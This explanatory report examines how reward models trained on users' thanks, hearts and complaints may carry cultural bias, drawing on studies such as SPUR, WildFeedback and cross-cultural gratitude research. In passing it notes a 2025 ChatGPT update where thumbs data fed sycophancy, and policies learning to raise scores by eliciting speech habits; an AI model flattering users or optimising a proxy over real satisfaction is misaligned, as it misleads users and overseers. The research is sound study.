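# Cultural bias in reward models trained on how users express satisfaction

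## From a user's thanks to a training reward

A reward model is software that scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. To build one, they need examples of answers that people liked, and some developers now take those examples from everyday conversations. Suppose two people ask a chatbot to fix the same spreadsheet formula, and both get a fix that works and are equally pleased. If one writes "amazing, thank you!" and the other moves on to the next task, only the first person's conversation gets a positive label.

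Cultures differ in when and how people thank, praise or complain, and so do communities that speak different dialects of one language. The users who express thanks may therefore not be a fair sample of those who are pleased. A reward model trained on these expressions may favour the tastes of people who voice approval most often, or in the form the software expects. Researchers have measured some parts of this bias. Other parts follow by calculation, and some are still conjecture.

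### How scores train a chatbot

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, or records of which answers people liked, and fit a reward model to it. Finally, the chatbot, which researchers call the policy at this step, writes answers, and developers adjust it using the reward model's scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each such update to ChatGPT makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. After enough updates, the policy writes whatever tends to score well.

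In the usual setup the preference data are comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, people are often better at choosing between answers than at writing ideal ones. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction:

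P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which in this example is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B.

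The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. This matters for the spreadsheet users because, whether they gush over everything or nothing, they can still say which of two answers is better. Subtracting one score from the other removes their general level of enthusiasm.

Ordinary users seldom see two answers side by side, however. They see one, and they react or they don't. The alternative is to train pointwise, on single answers, and predict the chance of a positive sign:

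P(positive sign | conversation, answer) = sigmoid(u(conversation, answer))

where u is again a score that the model computes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built such a model at Meta. It predicts whether an answer will get a heart, which users of Meta's chatbot can add by pressing on a message. (The word "pointwise" is slippery. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, use it for a model that scores one answer at a time but still trains on pairs.)

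Pointwise training does not compare two answers, so the effect of a user's general readiness to react does not cancel out. Nie and colleagues found a similar problem with Meta's social chatbots. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed considerably between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer. A model might also predict reactions from a user's language or dialect if reaction rates differ between them, though this is conjecture.

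### Why developers want signals from ordinary users

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one preference from a hired annotator costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs half a million dollars. Reactions in chat logs are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. Han and colleagues trained on a million answers, a hundred thousand of which had received a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, which implies a pool of roughly a hundred million answers.

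Cost can't be the only reason to learn from users, though, because a language model can supply a judgement for under a cent. The stronger argument is that annotators follow guidelines researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that their choices may not reflect what everyday users care about. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) goes further, arguing that exchanges with real users can teach preferences and social norms that coarse binary labels miss. There is also some evidence that drawing on more users helps. In *WILDREWARD* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, some of which drew on ten times as many users as the others. The models trained on data from more users did consistently better on a standard test.

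Complaints also contain usable information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked language models to improve answers from real conversations, with and without showing them the user's objection. A small model resolved the problem in 26% of cases without the objection and 53% with it; a larger one improved from 70% to 89%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the automatic grader agreed only weakly with a human check on these conversations. However, a parallel test on deliberately damaged answers, where the grader was much more reliable, also found that seeing the objection helped.

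Annotators are a small and unusual group, so the main argument for using users' signals is that they represent a larger and more varied population. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the users who leave signals resemble those who don't, and it depends heavily on that assumption when only one message in a thousand gets a heart.

The influence of users' signals also depends on their share of the reward. Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main signal because they found user signals noisy. Han and colleagues gave the heart model a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an existing set of signals. In all three products, the other signals would dilute a bias in the users' signals before it reached the policy. Dilution doesn't guarantee a small effect, since OpenAI believes that the thumbs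 data, along with other changes, weakened its main signal in an April 2025 update.

### From felt satisfaction to the trained policy

Between the pleased spreadsheet user and the next version of the chatbot lies a chain of five links:

felt satisfaction → expression → reading by software → reward model → trained policy

Felt satisfaction is how well the answer met the user's needs in the user's own judgement, whether or not the user says so. Developers cannot observe it directly, but they can observe satisfaction signals. A satisfaction signal is anything a user does unasked that developers interpret as approval or disapproval, such as thanks, a complaint, a repeated request or a heart. Han and colleagues acknowledge this distinction by calling hearts "practical proxies" for satisfaction.

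Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the gap between feeling and expression into one line:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the user tends to act on liking an answer, for example by copying the text, and 0 otherwise. The recorded value Y is 1 only when both are 1. Y is therefore 0 for a pleased user who does nothing, a displeased user who would not have acted on a better answer either, and a displeased user who would have copied a better answer.

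Wang and colleagues tested how much harm comes from treating those zeros as dislike. They took three public datasets of answers with explicit ratings, hid many of the positive ratings to imitate silent users, and trained reward models on what remained. On one dataset, a model that treated every zero as dislike explained 12% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 31% for their corrected method. On another, the figures were 55% and 79%. The uncorrected model did worse relative to the corrected one as fewer satisfied users gave feedback. In these simulations, T depends on the answer and the request, but not on who the user is. Cultural bias arises when T also depends on the user, that is, when groups differ in their expression rate, the share of satisfied (or dissatisfied) users who give a visible sign.

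Most user turns give no sign of whether the user was satisfied. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from public chat logs, and it labeled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Developers choose how to treat turns without a clear signal. The heart model treats an answer without a heart as a negative example, so a repair that worked for the quiet spreadsheet user still counts as negative. Peng and colleagues mostly discard neutral turns, so the same user usually has no effect on training. Both methods give users who express thanks more influence on the reward.

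Next, software has to interpret the signs users give. A heart needs little interpretation, but a written remark needs a satisfaction classifier, a program (now usually a language model with instructions) that labels the remark as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. Users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions correctly, so a system for coding assistants described in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records what the user expressed in one field and whether the verdict was fair in another.

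The labels then train the reward model, whose score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, stands for whatever the annotator or feedback system was responding to. If that was partly a habit of speech, the score partly rewards eliciting that habit, and the policy is trained to raise the score. Nie and colleagues found that their chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English. As part of the fix, they collected extra comparisons, because the reward model itself favoured English answers to Hindi requests. After the full set of fixes, the failure rate on a hard test fell from 75% to 1.5%. The example shows a reward model favouring one language in a product that millions of people use, but it is not evidence about thanks or hearts, because it concerns the language of the answer and the reward model was trained on annotators' choices.

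Some methods skip the fourth link. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the policy learns directly from the user's next message, without a separate reward model. In one example, a user asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. Training then makes the extra words less likely. Removing the reward model doesn't change the earlier links, so the policy still learns nothing from a user who shrugs and doesn't reply.

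### Different wants, different signs, different readings

Suppose the records show a positive sign after 6% of answers to one group of users and after 3% of answers to another. The second group may be just as satisfied as the first. Leaving aside false alarms, the visible rate is the product of three numbers: the share of answers that satisfy, the share of satisfied users who show it, and the share of those signs that the software recognises. Halving any one of them halves the visible rate. The figures below are invented.

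| Group | Satisfied | Show it | Software recognises it | Visible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 60% | 10% | 100% | 6% |
| Wants different answers | 30% | 10% | 100% | 3% |
| Shows satisfaction less | 60% | 5% | 100% | 3% |
| Has its signs misread | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |

The group that wants different answers might prefer a short, formal condolence letter to the long, warm one the chatbot writes. The group that shows less satisfaction likes the same letter as everyone else but says so half as often. The group whose signs the software misreads might write "not bad" as high praise, which the classifier labels neutral.

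Reticence and misreading are both forms of measurement bias, because they make people look less satisfied in the records than a comparison group that is equally satisfied. Both violate measurement invariance, the condition that equally satisfied people are equally likely to give a particular signal, whatever their group. Better measurement could in principle correct both biases.

For the group that wants different letters, even a perfect instrument would still show 30% against 60%, and correctly, because the chatbot does serve that group worse. A developer who assumed that these users were merely reserved, and doubled their count to compensate, would hide a real failure. Their case raises the question of whose wishes count, because a reward model that gives each answer a single score for everybody has to favor one kind of letter. Unless someone decides otherwise, it will tend to favor the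 kind preferred by the group with more labels in the data.

Developers already make such decisions, sometimes without framing them that way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues noticed that some complaints were personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They had a language model judge whether each complaint should apply to all future users who ask the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. The conversations were all in English. The test seems sensible for a vegan recipe, but it is less clear how it handles a preference that a whole community shares and the rest of the world does not. Taken literally, such a preference fails the test because it should not apply to all users.

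A "group" of users can be defined by country, language, dialect or culture, and data about one of these are a poor stand-in for data about another. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may not share a politeness norm, meaning a community's expectation about when and how to thank, praise, complain or soften a request. African American English, the variety that many Black Americans speak, and Standard American English, the variety that US schools and media treat as the norm, are both spoken in the United States. A Korean engineer may routinely write to a chatbot in English. Some of these distinctions are easier to detect in chat logs than others. Nie and colleagues monitored region and language when they selected training data, but neither would identify a user's dialect or politeness norm.

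Individuals also vary widely within any of these groups. Suppose two equally satisfied groups of the same size have expression rates of 10% and 5%. Someone guessing a satisfied user's group would be right two-thirds of the time after a thank-you but only about 51% of the time after silence, because both groups stay silent after at least 90% of satisfying answers. Yet over a million satisfying answers to each group, the first would produce 100,000 positive labels and the second 50,000.

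## How satisfaction is extracted from conversations

Chat logs don't come with labels showing whether users were satisfied. A developer who wants to train on them has to choose which signs of satisfaction to look for, find them in the text, decide what to do with the many messages that contain none, and turn the results into training examples. Every step requires judgment, and some of these choices determine whose satisfaction is counted.

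### Learning the signs from thumbs

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are easy to interpret, but most users ignore the buttons. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) uses the ratings to interpret what users write. Its method, SPUR, starts from Bing Copilot conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

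First, GPT-4 reads each conversation together with its thumb and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The combined lists are too long to process at once, so GPT-4 condenses them batch by batch, revising its summary each time, until it has a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction and another of ten signs of dissatisfaction. It then applies the rubrics to conversations that have no thumb. For each sign it decides whether the sign is present and, if so, estimates from 1 to 10 how much it affected the user's overall satisfaction. An absent sign gets 0. The conversation's score is

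R = (sum of the ten satisfaction scores) − (sum of the ten dissatisfaction scores)

If a user thanks the chatbot (8) but also corrects a date (5), the conversation scores 3.

GPT-4 predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an F1 score of 75% when given rubrics derived from about 400 rated Copilot conversations, and 68% without a rubric. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A publicly available reward model trained on other people's judgments scored only 53%, which supports the case for learning from the users themselves.

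However, the rubrics are based only on users who give thumbs ratings, so they can't learn from how people who never rate anything show satisfaction. Copilot is also multilingual, and a sign of satisfaction used only in a small language community probably wouldn't have made the top ten. This is an inference from how the method works, not a measured effect.

Lin and colleagues measured how much worse a rubric works on a product it wasn't learned from. On three sets of task-oriented conversations, replacing Copilot's rubrics with ones learned from those conversations improved F1 by 13% on average. For a booking chatbot, six of the ten satisfaction signs and eight of the ten dissatisfaction signs were not in Copilot's rubrics. The same comparison between languages would be a fairly direct test of whether one rubric fits them all.

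Measured satisfaction also depends on whether a developer looks at buttons or text. Lin and colleagues compared thumbs ratings with two text classifiers, one for gratitude and one for negative feedback, over a week of live Copilot traffic. Users gave more positive feedback by thumb and more negative feedback in writing. Two developers could therefore study the same users and reach opposite conclusions about how satisfied they are.

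### Finding thanks and complaints in text

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted SPUR's rubrics to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers collect their chats. GPT-4 labeled each remark using nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. The table shows how often human annotators used each label when they checked GPT-4's work.

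| Satisfaction | Share | Dissatisfaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 30.4% | Revision | 50.4% |
| Gratitude | 19.8% | Factual error | 18.6% |
| Getting there | 18.4% | Negative feedback | 9.6% |
| Acknowledgment | 15.6% | Style | 7.0% |
| Compliance | 4.6% | Insufficient detail | 5.5% |
| Humor | 3.5% | Unrealistic expectation | 4.8% |
| Positive closure | 2.8% | Ignored | 3.9% |
| Learning | 2.8% | No engagement | 0.2% |
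| Personal details | 2.1% | Lower quality | not listed |

"Getting there" means that the answer has improved but the user isn't fully satisfied. "Compliance" means that the user follows the chatbot's advice, and "no engagement" means that the user doesn't respond to its questions or suggestions. Under "personal details", a user who shares private information or opinions counts as satisfied.

GPT-4 labeled 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange, finding at least one satisfied remark in 5,447 (3.7%) and at least one dissatisfied remark in 13,582 (9.1%). To check the labels, four annotators read 50 conversations containing over 500 remarks. Shi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Between GPT-4 and the humans, kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.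 The humans agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.70 and 0.54, so much of the disagreement comes from remarks that are hard to classify.

GPT-4 caught 74% of the satisfied remarks but only 48% of the dissatisfied ones. In the full dataset, it labeled about 8,000 remarks as satisfied and 28,000 as dissatisfied. If the 50 conversations are typical of the full dataset, correcting for misses and false alarms would leave the satisfied count almost unchanged and raise the dissatisfied count to about 48,000.

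Estimates of how common such remarks are vary widely. In Shi and colleagues' data, 1.3% of remarks were satisfied and 4.4% dissatisfied. Peng and colleagues, who also used WildChat, found 1% and 17%, but they used a different classifier and different filters, and the two studies may not count messages in the same way. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's earlier paper, *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024), reported explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the conversations checked by hand. That is a share of conversations, and a long conversation gives the user many chances to comment.

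Peng and colleagues may also have lowered their count of thanks by removing user messages of fewer than five words before classification. They don't specify whether this rule covered follow-up messages as well as requests. If it did, it deleted every message that said only "Thanks!" or "Perfect answer", one of their own examples of a satisfied remark.

### Deciding what silence means

After most answers, the user continues without expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Peng and colleagues inspected a sample of these neutral follow-ups by hand and found that about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The other 14% were related questions, which might or might not indicate that the answer was useful.

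Developers treat these turns in incompatible ways. Meta's heart model counts them as negative, while Peng and colleagues discard most of them and instruct their classifier not to assume that users are satisfied just because they continue the topic. *BoRP* (2026), a method for evaluating chatbots, gives four points out of five when the user asks a logical follow-up question or starts a series of similar tasks, and five only for explicit praise in "high-energy words" such as "Awesome". If the quiet spreadsheet user then asked for a similar formula, the chatbot would earn four points.

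In Peng and colleagues' full procedure, the language model gpt-oss-120b sorts each follow-up into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement is meant for users who don't say thanks but build on the answer with evident interest, for example by calling it interesting and asking what happens at a larger scale. Peng and colleagues added this level because thanks were rare.

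They then relabeled a neutral turn as positive if the user made a positive remark within two turns of it and the two messages were similar in meaning. This added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They checked 20 such cases, and 90% supported the relabeling. Dropping the remaining neutral turns left 186,000 examples.

These figures imply that the final dataset has roughly 55,000 positive examples, or about 30% of the total. That is surprising, because negative follow-ups outnumbered positive ones 17 to 1 in the earlier sample. The rescued turns explain only part of the difference. Another likely source is an exception in the classifier's instructions. When a user's message is unclear, the classifier may judge the answer instead, labeling the turn as positive engagement if the answer is objectively good or as rejection if it is poor. The label then records the language model's assessment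 of the answer rather than the user's, so training gives some weight to quiet users' conversations without accounting for what those users thought.

None of these rules can detect the satisfaction of a user who reads a perfect answer and leaves, because there is no next message to classify. This is common, since most WildChat conversations have only one exchange.

To find out who stays silent, researchers need to estimate the satisfaction of people who never gave a rating. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, attempted this with a month of chat and phone support conversations at a consumer-goods company. Customers had rated 537 of the 8,880 conversations, about 6%. GPT-4.1 read every transcript and estimated the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for the conversations with a rating and 2.91 for those without. (The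 paper also gives 2.91 as the average over all 8,880, but the two group averages imply about 2.95.) This suggests that the customers who gave no rating were less satisfied than those who did.

However, both averages are the model's estimates, even the one for customers who gave ratings. Where the company had a rating from the chat itself, the estimates correlated with it at 0.65, which is decent but leaves plenty of room for error. There is nothing to check the estimates against for customers who gave no ratings.

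Another problem is that Hong and Potteiger told GPT-4.1 to give a 4 or 5 to a conversation that opens angrily but "closes with genuine thanks". If people who fill in surveys also tend to say thank you, the model will rate them above equally satisfied customers who do neither. Some of the gap between 3.62 and 2.91 could therefore come from a difference in manners. The study doesn't compare customers by language or culture. It comes from Dimension Labs, whose own platform produced the estimates.

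A better check is to have users rate every answer. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese-language conversations in which people rated each answer from 1 to 5. For 6,474 answers to 90 users, the judgments of a SPUR-style evaluator correlated with the users' own scores at only 0.13. A much simpler method, which reused scores from the same person's past conversations, reached 0.33. The comparison may be unfair to SPUR, which relies on how users react, because the task was to judge an answer from the conversation leading up to it. Still, the simple method's success suggests that people differ consistently in what they like, how they use the scale, or both.

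### Turning labels into training examples

Shi and colleagues turn complaints into pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The rejected answer is the one the user complained about. GPT-4 summarizes what the user wanted, such as a shorter and more direct reply, and writes the preferred answer to fit, following an added instruction to keep it safe. The user never sees this new answer. This produced 20,281 pairs.

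Training on these pairs helped, but much of the benefit may have come from GPT-4's writing rather than from the users. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, the small model Phi 3 improved its length-adjusted score from 24.3% to 34.9%. It reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on pairs that GPT-4 had both written and judged, with no user feedback. Qwen 2 scored slightly lower with the pairs based on complaints (39.4%) than with the pairs made without user feedback (40.6%).

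*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also reports mixed results. Using the content of users' feedback improved a model's answers to short questions written by researchers, but not to longer and more complex ones. The value of the feedback depended heavily on how good the user's original request was.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data may mostly reflect a minority of users who voice dissatisfaction. Their test set has a related limitation because they designed it to represent the majority view. They sorted requests and preferences into 70 clusters and selected the ten most typical cases from each. This is a sensible way to avoid testing a model on one person's quirks, but it would also make the test less likely to detect harm to a community whose preferences are unusual.

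Peng and colleagues train on single answers. They number the four remaining levels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and use ordinal regression, a method for categories that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For each conversation and answer, x, the model estimates three probabilities: that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The penalty for one example is

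L = −Σ [ I(y > k) log P(y > k | x) + (1 − I(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where I(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. In effect, the model answers three yes-or-no questions about each example and pays for its errors on all of them. The reward is the expected label:

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a reward of 2.6. If the user responded with an interested question (level 3), the penalty is about 0.72. If the user wrote "Thanks, this solves it" (level 4), the penalty is about 2.92, and training pushes the score up more strongly. The two users may have been equally pleased, but as in other pointwise training, the difference in how they express themselves doesn't cancel out.

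On standard tests, the resulting reward models are roughly competitive with conventional ones, which are trained on annotators' comparisons. The larger of the two, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on RewardBench, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer despite misleading differences in style and length, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. When Peng and colleagues used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, its average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%. With a conventional reward model, it rose to 60.4%.

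Peng and colleagues also tested their model on 948 conversations held back from training, and it predicted users' reactions much better than conventional reward models did. Before the test, though, two of the researchers read the complaints and removed any they thought reflected personal preference instead of a poor answer. Whether a complaint that a condolence letter is too familiar counts as personal preference could depend on who reads it.

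Peng and colleagues' correction for refusals shows how much a few labels can matter. Users often complain when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, so the researchers had a language model find complaints about justified refusals and fix the labels. It fixed about 572, or 0.3% of the dataset. When they trained the smaller reward model without this step, its accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, though it got better at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless. These labels all erred in the same direction on the same kind of request. A community's complaints could have a similarly large effect if software consistently misread them on some topic, but the experiment didn't test this.

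Peng and colleagues found that data from more users produced a better reward model. Because the datasets were equal in size, having more users meant fewer examples from each and less influence for any one person's habits, which could help even if everyone lived in the same city. The study counted users, not countries or dialects, and tested the models on a general benchmark. The result is a good reason to collect data from many people, but it doesn't show that adding users from another culture improves the model or that the model serves those users well.

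### Choices that can introduce bias

Developers can infer how satisfied users are from thanks or from complaints. In *WildFeedback*, half of the human annotators' satisfaction labels were for praise or gratitude. Half of their dissatisfaction labels were for requests to revise the answer, and only a tenth were for open criticism or annoyance. Users may not get what they need unless they ask for a revision, but they don't have to thank a chatbot to get the next answer. Positive labels may therefore depend more on politeness norms than negative ones do, although this is conjecture, and norms also affect how people ask for corrections. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats thanks in the next message as evidence of satisfaction, and a user pointing out an error as evidence that the chatbot failed to follow the instruction.

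*DRIFT* (2025) relies most heavily on complaints. It starts from the premise that real conversations contain plenty of dissatisfaction and little satisfaction. It uses the answer that drew a complaint as the rejected example, and the policy generates the preferred one, with fresh answers as training proceeds. Since this kind of method doesn't depend on users saying thanks, differences in how often people do so would matter much less, but differences in how readily they complain would matter more, because someone who puts up with a bad answer contributes no training examples.

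If developers drop silent turns, a reticent group has less influence on what the reward model learns. Counting those turns as negative is worse, because the model may learn that the answers this group likes are bad.

Language filters can remove a whole group of users from the data. Zhao and colleagues, who released WildChat in 2024, report that about 53% of its turns were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. Shi and colleagues describe no language filter, so they presumably kept conversations in other languages. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese. They used a later and larger release of WildChat, but if its mix of languages is similar, they discarded about a third of it. People who write only in Russian or Spanish therefore have no influence on the resulting reward model. The Korean engineer who writes in English remains in the data but is counted as an English speaker.

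Finally, both teams wrote their rubrics in English. All of Peng and colleagues' sample remarks, such as "Perfect answer" and "That's all I need", are in English too, even though the classifier also had to label Chinese conversations. They rescued neutral turns by measuring similarity with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which its developers trained mainly on English text, so it may have been less reliable for Chinese. The five-word minimum is also ambiguous in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Peng and colleagues found little noise when they checked 100 of the finished examples, but they reported a single result for both languages. A problem confined to the Chinese examples could be hard to see in a sample of that size.

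## How thanks, complaints and ratings differ across cultures

Thanks and complaints in chat logs would be a fair measure of satisfaction if equally satisfied people thanked and complained at the same rate in every culture. Linguists and psychologists have compared these habits across cultures for decades. Their findings suggest which differences to look for in chat logs, but they studied people dealing with other people, and the habits may not carry over to machines.

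### Politeness as strategy and as place

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the best-known theory of politeness in 1978 and expanded it in 1987. Its central idea, as Chen explains in *Chinese Politeness*, is that everyone has "face", a public image that they want others to respect. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish that others approve of what one wants. Many ordinary remarks put someone's face at risk, and Brown and Levinson call these face-threatening acts. A complaint threatens the hearer's positive face because it implies that they did something badly. Hartley's *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Face-Threat and Face-Management in Potential Complaint Situations* (1998) points out that the complainer also risks seeming overcritical. Thanking someone slightly threatens the speaker's own face, because it admits a debt.

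In the theory, the amount of softening depends on the weight of the act:

W = P + D + R

P is the hearer's power over the speaker, D is the social distance between them, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers that kind of act. The greater these are, the more cautiously the speaker words the act. Suppose a user finds the chatbot's condolence letter too familiar. They could say so bluntly ("This is too chatty"). More cautiously, they could add some warmth ("Nice start, let's make it more formal") or some deference ("Sorry to trouble you again, but could it be a little more formal?"). They could also just hint ("My aunt was a very formal person") or say nothing. A satisfaction classifier would easily catch the blunt version but might well miss the hint, and if the user said nothing, it would have no text to classify.

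This explains how people in two cultures could feel the same but say different things. Where people consider criticism serious, R is high, and they keep quiet at a level of annoyance that would make others speak up. But the three terms have no agreed units, so nobody can use the formula to calculate an expression rate.

Several Asian linguists objected that the theory treats politeness too much as a matter of individual choice. Yoshiko Matsumoto gave the example of "Today is Saturday," which Japanese speakers can end with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, depending on whom they are talking to. The statement threatens nobody's face, but the speaker still has to choose an ending. Matsumoto concluded that politeness in Japanese mostly acknowledges where people stand in relation to one another. Sachiko Ide used the term *wakimae*, or discernment, for the sense of what a situation requires, and contrasted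 it with deliberate strategy. Yueguo Gu drew up separate maxims for Chinese in reaction to Brown and Levinson's claim that their theory was universal, as Zhou and Zhang (2018) recount. One of Gu's maxims is modesty. Chen had found in an earlier study that Brown and Levinson's theory accounted for how Americans reply to compliments, while a maxim of modesty accounted for how Chinese speakers do.

Other linguists think the critics overstated their case. In *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Pizziconi argues that Japanese speakers protect face in much the same ways as everyone else, and that cultures differ in what counts as a loss of face and in how openly people have to attend to it. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, agrees with the critics about place but notes that speakers' use of honorifics varies too much for social norms to dictate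 it. For instance, university students often drop the polite suffix *san* from a close friend's name, which signals that they belong together, but doing so in front of the friend's parents may be rude.

A polite phrase is weak evidence of satisfaction if the speaker could not have left it out. Japanese speakers say *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, literally a request to be treated favorably, when they first meet someone and when they close ordinary requests. If a classifier labeled the phrase as gratitude, it would record satisfaction with an answer the user had not seen yet. Persian ritual politeness, with its conventional offers and refusals, poses a similar problem. A fixed formula can also hide displeasure, since a dissatisfied user may write it too.

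### How often people say thank you

The most direct evidence on thanking comes from video recordings analyzed in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (Floyd, Rossi and colleagues, 2018). Unattended cameras recorded people in homes and communities where one of eight languages was spoken. In samples from these recordings, the researchers identified every request, such as asking someone to pass the salt, until they had about 200 per language and 1,597 in all. The other person gave an immediate, clear response to 1,057 of these requests, doing what was asked 928 times and refusing 129 times.

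The researchers then checked whether the person who had asked showed any appreciation right afterwards. They defined appreciation broadly, counting a nod or a remark such as "Sweet" from someone who had just been allowed a biscuit. One speaker of Murrinhpatha, an Australian language, told a helper, "That's right, you're beautiful."

Even so, people expressed gratitude for only 51 of the 928 fulfilled requests (5.5%). English speakers did so in 18 of 124 cases, and speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador, in none of 96. The other rates in the table are calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression, which also reproduce the English figure.

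| Language | Place | Gratitude after a fulfilled request |
|---|---|---|
| English | United Kingdom | 14.5% |
| Italian | Italy | 13.5% |
| Murrinhpatha | Northern Australia | 4.5% |
| Russian | Russia | 3.1% |
| Polish | Poland | 2.2% |
| Lao | Laos | 2.0% |
| Siwu | Ghana | 0.8% |
| Cha'palaa | Ecuador | 0% |

Silence was the normal response to a favor in every language. Even English speakers, whose parents teach them to say thank you, said nothing after six favors out of seven. A developer who treats silence as dislike would therefore misjudge most satisfied people in all eight places, though the share would vary from place to place.

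Floyd and colleagues describe the variation between languages as "minor", which is fair for their question. They wanted to know whether cooperation depends on spoken thanks, and people everywhere mostly helped one another and mostly didn't say thank you. In a dataset built from thanks, however, the ratio between the rates matters more than the absolute difference. English speakers expressed gratitude about six and a half times as often as Polish speakers. If that ratio held in chat logs, which is conjecture, Polish users would need six or seven times as many satisfying answers to contribute the same number of positive labels.

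The exact ratios are very uncertain because the counts are small. The Siwu figure is based on one expression of gratitude in 125 fulfilled requests. The regression estimated that the odds of gratitude were 21 times higher in English than in Siwu, but given the standard error, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 160. Lao, Polish, Russian and Murrinhpatha did not differ reliably from Siwu. Cha'palaa had no cases in 96, but its true rate could still be 3%.

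The coding also has a weakness. Each researcher coded the language they specialized in, and the team checked consistency by having the other seven researchers code some of the English cases. Agreement was acceptable, but this doesn't show whether a second person would have found the same expressions of gratitude in Siwu or Lao, where they are less conventional and presumably harder to spot.

Another limit is that the people in the videos were mostly family, friends and neighbors. Floyd and colleagues explain the lack of thanks by the duties such people have to one another. Someone who passes the salt at dinner is doing their part, and the other person will return the favor in time. They note that people seem to say thank you more often in shops and other service encounters. A chatbot may be more like a shop assistant than a relative, so the rates could be higher in all languages and the ratios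 between them could differ. The study also recorded only whether people got what they asked for, not how pleased they were.

In some communities, an explicit thank-you can do social harm. Thanking is so rare in Lao and Siwu that it may sound bizarre or out of place. Cha'palaa has no conventional phrase for it, and speakers who know the Spanish word *gracias* can't translate it into Cha'palaa. Floyd and colleagues also cite older research on South Asia to support their point that people in many cultures find thanking odd or rude. This is probably because thanks treat help as a favor, which can sound cold and distant between people who are close and owe each other help.

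People can also express gratitude by apologizing. Japanese speakers often thank someone with *sumimasen*, which also means "I'm sorry" or "excuse me" and acknowledges the trouble the other person has gone to. Gratitude is linked to debt outside Japan too. *Cross-Cultural Nomological Network of Gratitude* (Srirangarajan, Oshio and colleagues, 2020) reviews research in which people in Britain were more likely than Americans to associate gratitude with indebtedness, embarrassment and guilt. In another study it discusses, South Korean students gained less than American students from writing letters of gratitude, possibly because the exercise also made them feel indebted. A user who writes "sorry to have put you through all that" may be thanking the chatbot, but a rubric based on the word "thanks" would not count it.

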